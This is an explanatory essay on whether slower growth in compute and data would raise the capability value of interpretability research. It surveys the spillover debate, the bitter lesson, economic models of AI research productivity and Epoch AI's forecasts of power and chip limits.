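# Would a Slowdown in Compute and Data Scaling Make Understanding Models a Bigger Source of AI Capability?

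## The spillover worry and the reply from the bitter lesson

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. As it processes an input, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers search these lists for features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a language, a person's name or a mistake in code. Features emerge in training and nobody writes them in by hand, so a company can sell a model to millions of people without being able to explain a particular answer.

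Many people work on interpretability because they want AI to be safe. A researcher who can read a model's internals might catch it deceiving users or find out why it fails. The same knowledge may also help others build a stronger model. An increase in AI capability caused by safety research is called a capability spillover, and safety researchers have argued for years over how large the spillover from interpretability is. A common reply is that AI improves mainly because developers use more computation and data, so better understanding adds little by comparison. That reply may not hold if growth in computation and data slows.

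### How developers train and scale a model

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in two main stages. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and code and predicts at each point which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. After each batch of guesses the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little, so that the right tokens become more probable. The score is the pretraining loss,

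L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it),

that is, the average over N tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four tokens. Good prediction of text is equivalent to good compression of it, and for that reason Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this simple process as the source of a model's intelligence, which the other methods mostly harness.

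The most important of those other methods is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so it captures only part of a model's ability.

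Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data with more computation, or compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI multiplied the amount of pretraining by about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of the progress between them came from doing roughly the same thing at larger and larger scale. The labs then shifted effort to reinforcement learning, and for a time pretraining looked stalled. Pretraining progress has since sped up sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures from tests of its models on a fixed set of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen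 by about 0.156 a year since February 2026.

More compute lowers the loss, and so do better algorithms and data. Improvements in algorithms and data are called software progress, and they let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company would measure software progress. Say a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the new methods are a little over three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency. In the example it grows tenfold in a year, and about half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from software.

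Software progress can happen without model understanding, which is knowledge of *why* a model or a training method works. Developers can find a better method by trying fifty variants and keeping the best one, without knowing why it works better. Most of the argument depends on how much software progress comes from understanding and how much from trial and error, and nobody measures this directly.

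### The worry, step by step

People who know why a machine works are usually better able to improve it. Suppose a safety team looks inside a language model and discovers why it loses track of long documents, and the explanation suggests a change to the network's design or training data. The team publishes the finding because safety researchers elsewhere need it. Engineers at the large labs read the paper, try the change and keep it if it helps. Their next model is then better than it would otherwise have been, or reaches the same level of ability sooner.

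Any step in this chain can fail. The explanation may be wrong or too vague to act on, or the labs may have found the same fix by experiment a year earlier. Counting an earlier arrival as a harm also assumes that safety work needs time that faster progress takes away. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes this last step explicit. It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned artificial general intelligence leads to catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress towards it as plainly bad. It rejects the common excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. The excuse has some force, because it limits the damage to the time until somebody else would have made the discovery, but the post argues that it doesn't meet the high bar of evidence needed to justify such acceleration.

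AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* teaches students that safety research may speed up capabilities by accident, and that researchers should aim to advance safety faster than capabilities. This rule is hard to apply to interpretability because the knowledge it produces is so general. An account of how a network stores facts could help almost anyone who builds one, while a filter that blocks dangerous requests has few other uses.

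### Sutton's examples and the inference from them

The reply relies on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In each of his examples, such methods beat systems built on human knowledge of the problem. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years building in an understanding of the game. Twenty years later in Go, search combined with learning from self-play made the earlier hand-built knowledge irrelevant or worse. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal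 tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In computer vision, deep networks have replaced nearly all of the earlier methods, which searched images for edges and other hand-designed features.

Sutton argues that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off because the knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to improve with more computation. Meanwhile, far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. The roboticist Rodney Brooks posted a critical reply within a week, Brooks (2019), *A Better Lesson*.

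Sutton doesn't write about interpretability, but others extend his argument to it roughly as follows. Improvements that come from studying a model's internals are a form of human insight, and the advantage from human insight lasts only until the next, larger generation of models wipes it out. A lab that adopts such an improvement therefore gains little that scale would not soon have given it, so publishing the research does little harm.

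A blunter version appeals to the track record. In 2023 a post on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities and suggested that they work out how modern systems perform so well instead. One commenter objected that the two activities are hard to separate, since good interpretability tools are debugging tools of a kind "known to be very useful for capability progress". Another asked for a single example of a major advance that such work had decisively influenced, and said that research into the transparency of models had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". A third offered Hyena Hierarchy, a network design meant to handle much longer texts, on the condition that it delivered what its paper promised. The paper cites Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence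 of the current token and copy what followed it.

A citation is weak evidence of decisive influence, so the demand for an example did not get a full answer. But the sceptic's record also has a weakness, because it comes from years when developers multiplied compute at an extraordinary rate, which would have made a modest contribution from insight hard to see. The record would look the same whether interpretability had small effects and scale had large ones, or interpretability had moderate effects and scale had enormous ones. The sceptic also proposed a test that compares a safety technique's effect on general ability with its effect on a safety goal. That test would detect a technique that directly makes a model more capable, but it would miss an idea that a reader takes from the paper and applies to something else.

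### Potts's objection: insight that scales

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, disputes a different step in the inference. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he accepts that highly customised systems lose to simple ones that scale, but denies that an improvement drawn from interpretability has to be customised.

The example is positional encoding. A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, takes in all the tokens of a text at once, so it needs a separate signal for their order. Early transformers used absolute encodings, which tie this signal to each token's numbered place in the text. Researchers identified the limits of this scheme. They then studied the network and the representations it had learned, and devised schemes that scale better and helped make today's very long inputs possible. "Simply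 scaling absolute positional encodings was not going to suffice," Potts writes. The new schemes contain no expert knowledge of grammar or the world, so the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect larger models to make them obsolete.

Sutton's own examples leave room for this. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain kinds of invariance. Both are human ideas about images, and they survived because they let a network make better use of data and compute. The bitter lesson is an argument against insight that replaces learning, but understanding a model can also yield insight that makes learning more efficient.

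Potts's case is weaker as evidence about interpretability in the strict sense. Potts describes the positional encoding work as "guided by interpretability in a broad sense", and counts ad hoc analysis, intuition and heuristic experiment as part of the field. Much of that involves understanding models without closely examining their activations or features. A sceptic could accept every example, including the handful of improved models that Potts credits to narrower interpretability work, and still doubt that the detailed study of individual features has done much for capability. This breadth matters less for the spillover worry, because a lab gains from a useful explanation whatever field produced it. Potts also welcomes improved models, and urges interpretability researchers to "book some more concrete wins" of this kind.

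Potts also answers engineers who think analysis is overrated and that, at this early stage, gathering evidence in a messy way is more efficient than stopping to build theories. Their argument is stronger when a lab has plenty of compute for messy experiments than when it does not.

### The premise that scale keeps growing

Sutton argues that the bitter lesson holds because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, and that researchers go wrong by working as if the amount available to them were constant. If it were constant, he writes, drawing on human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance". The bitter lesson is therefore a conditional claim, which would remain true but become irrelevant if scaling slowed.

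Interpretability would not necessarily take over. Sutton's aside concerns knowledge of a domain, such as chess, whereas model understanding is knowledge of the learning system itself. His phrase "one of the only ways" also leaves room for others, including trial and error. A February 2026 article on the economics site Econlib goes further than Sutton and argues that, because energy costs and data limits constrain scaling, much better AI will need efficiency and algorithmic cleverness as well as brute force. One reader replied, correctly, that calling for better general learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. The reader added that labs are automating AI research, so people may have little to do with finding those algorithms.

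The balance may already have moved from compute toward better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That figure covers only training compute, and McCandlish still called compute an important foundation of AI research.

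A slowdown could affect the largest training run, the compute a lab spends on experiments, or the supply of data, and these need not slow together. A legal ceiling on the size of a single run would leave a lab's experiments untouched and might free chips for them. A shortage of electricity would limit both the largest run and the experiments. If good text ran out, a lab could have spare chips but nothing new to pretrain on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, raise that last possibility without predicting it, since they did not test how far synthetic data, which models write themselves, can make up for the shortage. Their study also gives a reason to expect some insight to lose value in a slowdown. In their view, better model designs contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because they kept training stable and within memory limits.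 Knowing how to train a model ten times larger is of little use to a lab that is not allowed or not able to train one.

Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt another kind of common limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Labs could keep improving their models under a compute limit by developing better software, but a loss limit would restrict that too, because better methods also lower the loss. As Kaplan summarises the plan, labs would stay at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone, so progress in interpretability could become a condition for the next round of scaling.

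### What "a bigger lever" could mean

People who ask whether understanding models would become a bigger source of capability may mean its share of all gains, the absolute size of the gain it brings, or the gain per researcher. An example with invented figures shows how these measures can differ. In the example, training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, with model understanding contributing a factor of 1.10 to that threefold gain. Because the factors multiply, the shares below use logarithms.

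| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Part due to model understanding | Its share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and software both grow | 12× | 1.10× | 4% |
| Training compute stops growing, software continues | 3× | 1.10× | 9% |
| Research compute shrinks as well, and software slows | 1.5× | 1.05× | 12% |

The share rises in every row, even in the last, where understanding contributes only about half as much as before. The share almost has to rise when growth from the other source falls sharply, but the rise still matters for the spillover worry, which is about when capabilities arrive. Although capability arrives later overall in the slower world, a single improvement of 1.10× brings a given level of capability forward by about a month when effective compute grows threefold a year, compared with two weeks when it grows twelvefold.

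To judge how capable models will be at a given time, one needs to know the absolute gain, which can fall in a slowdown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as the joint product of researchers and research compute, with neither much use without the other because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Some gains also grow with the size of the training run. In Davidson's example, which again uses invented numbers, a design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If runs stop growing, such discoveries never reach their full value.

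Gain per researcher matters most to somebody deciding what to work on, and it can fall while the total gain rises. If labs short of chips put three times as many people on understanding models, and the yearly contribution of that work rose from 1.10× to 1.20×, the total would nearly double while the gain per person fell by more than a third. Scarce compute can also either raise or lower the gain per researcher. Each researcher can run fewer experiments, which lowers what they can achieve, but knowing why a method fails becomes more valuable because it lets them skip twenty variants that would have failed for the same reason. A cap on the largest training run that leaves research compute alone could thus raise the share, the absolute gain and the gain per researcher together, whereas a chip shortage that cuts into experiments could raise the share and lower the other two.

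## What models of AI research predict when compute growth slows

The simplest argument that a slowdown would make model understanding a bigger source of capability takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a lab studies its model's internals and finds a way to reach the same capability with 1.3 times less training compute. Without the discovery, the lab could have reached that point by waiting until it had 1.3 times as much compute. The wait, in months, is

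12 × ln 1.3 / ln g,

where g is the factor by which training compute grows in a year. With fourfold growth the discovery saves 2.3 months of waiting. With 1.5-fold growth it saves 7.8.

The comparison overstates the discovery's value, because a lab that waits also gains from its other software improvements. If those triple efficiency every year with or without a slowdown, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without one and 4.5-fold with one, and the same discovery brings capability forward by 1.3 months and 2.1 months respectively. Slower scaling then raises the discovery's value by about two thirds, rather than more than tripling it. The calculation also doesn't show whether a lab short of compute would keep making such discoveries at the same rate. Economists and forecasters have built models of AI research that bear on this question, and they disagree mainly about how much new ideas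 depend on compute.

### A model in which compute drives everything

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that software progress slows in step with compute. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a steady exponential rate.

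Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute,

Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the lab's algorithms. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute that the lab spends on experiments. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery. A positive β means that each proportional improvement is harder to find than the one before. The economist Charles Jones used equations of this type in 1995 to describe research in a whole economy.

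Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A runs ahead of E, this ratio falls and discovery slows; if A lags, discovery speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles at the point where the top and bottom of the ratio grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so that fourfold growth a year counts as ln 4. The time horizon then follows

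growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant, since the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates. If training and experimental compute also keep a fixed ratio to each other, everything on the right moves with total compute, and halving its growth halves the growth of the horizon. Compute that used to quadruple each year would only double, and a horizon that used to double in seven months would need fourteen.

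If γ is constant, then among models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, log horizon plotted against log compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes trained by nearly identical methods. They estimated the horizons from benchmark scores, and also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, with less care than METR usually takes. After they allowed for differences in level between models and benchmarks, one shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 data points. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama size on the same body of text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, with a slope of about 0.45.

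They do not regard the result as decisive, since it rests on two families and some flattening remains. It also concerns only one of the two equations, the one for how capability responds to effective compute. The dispute about understanding is about whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiments are scarce. The historical trend cannot show whether they do, because compute and software grew steadily together. If software had improved by a fixed factor every year regardless of compute, the horizon would have followed the same straight line.

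Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. In their projection, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays grow. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay becomes seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and the dates depend on one company's spending plans as of September 2025.

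The model's main acknowledged limitation is that it treats experimental compute as the only driver of discovery. Neither human nor AI researchers can make up for missing chips, so the model rules out by assumption a runaway in which AI systems keep improving their own software on fixed hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives this assumption some support, arguing that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead leaves out experimental compute and asks only when AI labour can replace human labour, though it concedes that experimental compute might be a strong complement to labour and hold progress back.

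### When software slows too, and when it does not

Much depends on the second equation, as an example with round numbers illustrates. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, and then compute growth falls to twofold a year.

| Case | Training compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Software's share of growth | Time gained from a one-off 1.3× discovery |
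|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 44% | 1.3 months |
| Compute slows, software does not | 2× | 3× | 6× | 61% | 1.8 months |
| Both slow in proportion | 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 44% | 2.5 months |

If software progress doesn't slow when compute growth does, its share of overall growth rises to 61%. If it slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, its share stays the same. The lab then makes fewer discoveries, but each is worth more than in the other case, and almost twice as much as before the slowdown, because other progress is slower.

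The 3× figure is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a best guess of about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, software's share is 62% before any slowdown.

Software progress would not slow immediately, either. Suppose that λ = 1, so that doubling experimental compute doubles the current rate of discovery, and that β is chosen so that the model reproduces the first row of the table. When compute growth drops to twofold, software's share jumps to 61%, because the lab still has the experimental compute it accumulated when growth was faster. The share falls to 51% after one year and 48% after two, and eventually returns to 44%. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition, arguing that it takes only months while compute grows fast and slightly longer in a slowdown.

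The proportional result also requires training and experimental compute to slow together. If a treaty froze the largest training run but didn't limit experiments, the term for C would drop to zero, while software would continue to grow threefold a year and supply all the growth in effective compute. But software might not keep that pace. According to Epoch AI, part of what researchers measure as software progress comes from scaling up a few old ideas whose savings grow with the size of the training run, so a freeze on training runs would stop further gains from this source. Models of AI research typically count research effort, sometimes with experimental compute, and omit this effect.

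### Putting researchers back in

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues tested what happens if progress depends on researchers as well as compute. They used an earlier estimate that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research and compute one third, and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour made little difference because it had been growing much more slowly than compute, so a lab that kept hiring at its usual rate would offset little of a compute slowdown.

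That leaves the case in which labour becomes much more effective than before, which is what better understanding might achieve. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of software research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this formula, labour measures how fast people work, and compute means research compute. A labour value of 2 means everyone at the company does everything twice as fast, which is worth a good deal more than having twice as many employees. The formula gives the pace at one moment, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

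Halving research compute cuts the pace of algorithmic progress to 0.5^0.45, or 0.73, of what it was. To restore it, effective labour has to rise by a factor of 2^(0.45/0.55), or 1.76. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for each exponent. If the exponent is 0.3 for compute and 0.7 for labour, labour has to rise by a factor of 1.35. If they are swapped, the factor is 5. Greenblatt also attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so if training runs kept growing as before, halving research compute would slow overall AI progress to about 0.82 of its former rate.

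If compute grows more slowly, the extra labour needed to compensate compounds each year. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculates with the same exponents that tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, research input would rise 1.2-fold, and effective labour would have to grow by an extra factor of 1.76 each year to make up the difference, or 5.5 over three years.

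Much of the labour now runs on chips too. AI agents write code and launch experiments at the large labs, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). A chip shortage would therefore limit both terms of Greenblatt's formula. Because AI labour itself uses compute, past gains are also hard to attribute. Tadepalli uses the formula to argue that AI labour explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with 80% in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Human understanding is one of the few inputs that need no chips, although interpretability research on large models uses some.

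### Substitutes and complements

Greenblatt's formula builds in an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below. Kwa uses butter and margarine as an example of substitutes, and left and right shoes as an example of complements. Greenblatt's formula has σ equal to exactly 1, a form known as Cobb-Douglas. The general version is

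pace = (0.45 × compute^ρ + 0.55 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where both inputs start at 1. The table applies it to a lab that loses half or three quarters of its research compute.

| Elasticity σ | Pace after compute halves | Labour needed to restore the pace | Labour needed if compute falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.69 | 5.5× | no amount is enough |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0.73 | 1.76× | 3.1× |
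| 2 (substitutes) | 0.75 | 1.5× | 2.0× |

The immediate damage is much the same in every row. What differs is whether anything other than compute can repair it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years. If labs respond by raising compute per employee more than in proportion, compute and employees are substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58. They then considered that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and counted research compute in units of full-size training runs. Models grew so quickly that the cost of each run rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable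 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers achieve nothing without matching experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later, very different estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio were constant, but if it has shifted over the years, the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest that labs give teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much more they would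 achieve with twice as much of either.

With so little data, people argue from how research works. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), argues that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask readers to imagine a lab with the usual compute and a smaller, slower workforce. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less progress should expect a lab with a faster workforce to make much more. This inference is weaker if labour and compute are complements. At σ = 0.5, halving labour cuts the pace by 35%, but even unlimited labour raises it only 2.2 times. On the other side, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations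 "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If so, researchers still need enough compute to test innovations at large scale.

Understanding models can act like extra compute or like extra labour, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side of this debate. If it lets a lab skip trials that would have failed, the lab gets more results from each chip-hour, as if it had more compute. But if researchers catalogue a model's features and come away with fifty ideas for changing its architecture, each of which needs a trial, the effect resembles extra labour, because the lab has more to test and no more compute to test it with.

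If compute and labour are complements, a compute shortage increases the proportional gain from understanding that saves experiments and reduces the gain from understanding that helps researchers produce ideas. With σ = 0.5 again, before the shortage, understanding that yields 1.2 times as many results per chip-hour speeds up research by 8%, and understanding that makes researchers 1.2 times as productive in ideas speeds it up by 10%. After the lab loses half its compute, these gains become 12% and 7%. Under Greenblatt's formula, they are 9% and 11% both before and after the shortage. If the inputs are substitutes, the lab can replace lost experiments with thought, so additional ideas gain value and savings on experiments lose some. Scarce compute therefore makes experiment-saving knowledge more valuable in proportional terms only when σ is below 1.

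Whitfill and Wu also include a number, x, for how far a lab can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000, and the lab can run a thousand informative experiments with the compute of one full-scale run. They treat x as fixed, but understanding why an improvement works can raise it by helping researchers predict whether the improvement will still work in a larger model. This may be the clearest place in these models where interpretability could replace compute, though nobody has measured how much it does.

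In their full-size-experiment version, the effect of a slowdown depends on whether research compute or training compute slows more. The number of full-size experiments a lab can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. If both slow at the same rate, that number doesn't change and software progress need not slow, contrary to what Whitfill, Snodin and Becker conclude. If a rule freezes the size of training runs while research compute keeps tripling every year, the number of full-size experiments also triples every year. Experiments then stop being scarce, and knowledge that reduces the number needed matters less. A shortage that limits research compute more than training compute makes experiments scarcer and that knowledge more valuable.

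### Why a one-off gain fades

The analysis so far covers the pace of research at one moment. Over several years, the pace also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose interpretability gives a lab a test that identifies experiments likely to fail early on, so that every chip-hour yields twice as many results. In the equation for dA/dt, this is the same as doubling E once.

With the growth rates from before the slowdown and λ = 1 again, the logarithmic growth rate of software doubles on the day the lab adopts the test. It is 33% above its old level after six months, 14% after a year, and 3% after two years. The boost fades because the lab has used up the easier ideas sooner and has to look for harder ones. But software efficiency stays 1.73 times what it would have been, a lead equal to 2.7 months of progress when effective compute grows 12-fold a year. In the proportional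 slowdown, the same one-off gain leaves the same lead, but it equals 5.3 months of progress, and the boost takes twice as long to fade.

Understanding would have to keep improving to make up for a lasting slowdown. If research compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, the yield of each chip-hour must double every year to keep software growing at its old rate of threefold a year. The yield would have to rise 4.8-fold every year to also offset slower growth in training compute and keep effective compute growing 12-fold a year.

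Understanding probably can't do that for long, because savings of this kind have a limit. If nine in ten of a lab's experiments fail, predicting every failure would raise the yield tenfold, which equals a little over three years of annual doubling. Cunningham and colleagues describe such limits as one cause of "growth spurts". Their example is the code that runs on the chips. If it reaches 50% of the hardware's theoretical speed, improvements can at most double its speed. Another cause is that a process may have several necessary steps. If two steps use equal amounts of compute and a discovery cuts one step's use to zero, total compute use halves, and further progress on that step saves nothing.

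A boost to the growth rate would not fade if progress fed on itself strongly enough. Better models speed up AI research, so a gain from understanding would also speed up later research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress sustains itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents launched, and it has been rising. At 9%, the feedback prolongs a boost and leaves a larger lead, but the growth rate still returns to its earlier level. Above 15%, even a single insight would speed up all later progress.

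### Whether scarcity steers invention towards saving compute

None of these models predicts how much effort a lab will put into understanding, but an idea from economics suggests that a compute shortage would increase it. John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, firms direct their inventions towards using less of it. By that reasoning, expensive compute should push AI labs towards any knowledge that saves compute.

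A firm gains as much from a dollar saved on a cheap input as from a dollar saved on an expensive one, so a high price alone does not make an input the best one to improve. The gain also depends on how much of the input the firm uses. In Daron Acemoglu's work on directed technical change, a scarce input's high price rewards inventions that use it more efficiently, while an invention that improves an abundant input applies to more units. The price effect is stronger when the inputs are complements, and the quantity effect is stronger when they are substitutes.

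By the formula above, a 1% improvement in the use of compute raises the pace of research by 0.45% before the shortage. After compute halves, the same improvement raises it by 0.62% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.37% if σ is 2. If σ is 1, the figure stays at 0.45%, so scarcity gives a lab no new reason to redirect its research. Hicks's prediction for AI labs thus depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu estimated at 2.58 in one version of their model and at about zero in the other.

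A lab must also expect the shortage to last, since a brief one would not justify reorganising its research, and there must be savings left to find. It may devote a larger share of its research to saving compute but make less progress in total, because its overall research effort has shrunk. Even if these conditions hold, the inventions it pursues need not involve understanding models. Faster chip code, lower-precision number formats and AI agents that choose experiments by trial and error all save compute, and a lab would pursue whichever gave the most for its money.

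US limits on chip exports to China offer a rough test of Hicks's prediction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the shortage pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those hit by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This fits the prediction loosely, but chip companies that lose access to foreign technology have an obvious reason to develop their own, which is a way to make the scarce input rather than use less of it. Spending and patents also measure effort better than results, and neither shows whether the Chinese developers became more efficient by understanding their models or by trying many variants.

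## Forecasts of limits on power, chips, money and data

Models of AI research assume a slowdown in compute and calculate its effects. To predict whether a slowdown is coming, most forecasters estimate how much electricity, how many chips and how much text will be available, then calculate the largest training run each supply would allow.

### The 2024 estimate

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute, then growing about fourfold a year, could physically keep growing at that pace through 2030. Its researchers conservatively estimated the supply of each input. They assumed that a training run would last two to nine months and that one company could gather only 10% to 40% of the available chips and power.

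| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

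The H100 is an Nvidia chip whose speed is used as a common unit for measuring chips of all makes. The latency limit exists because many training steps must happen one after another, and each takes some minimum time no matter how many chips a company owns.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be technically feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's by as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Power would run short first and chips second. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

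Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. That cluster needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's requirement. That is about 6 GW, compared with about 1 GW for the largest aluminium smelters.

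### Power

Power for AI data centres has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. It expected those in the United States to have about 30 GW by 2030, up from about 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of the AI compute sold since 2022 at 72%. If the US share of power is the same, the United States had more than 20 GW at the end of 2025, about two thirds of the 2030 forecast.

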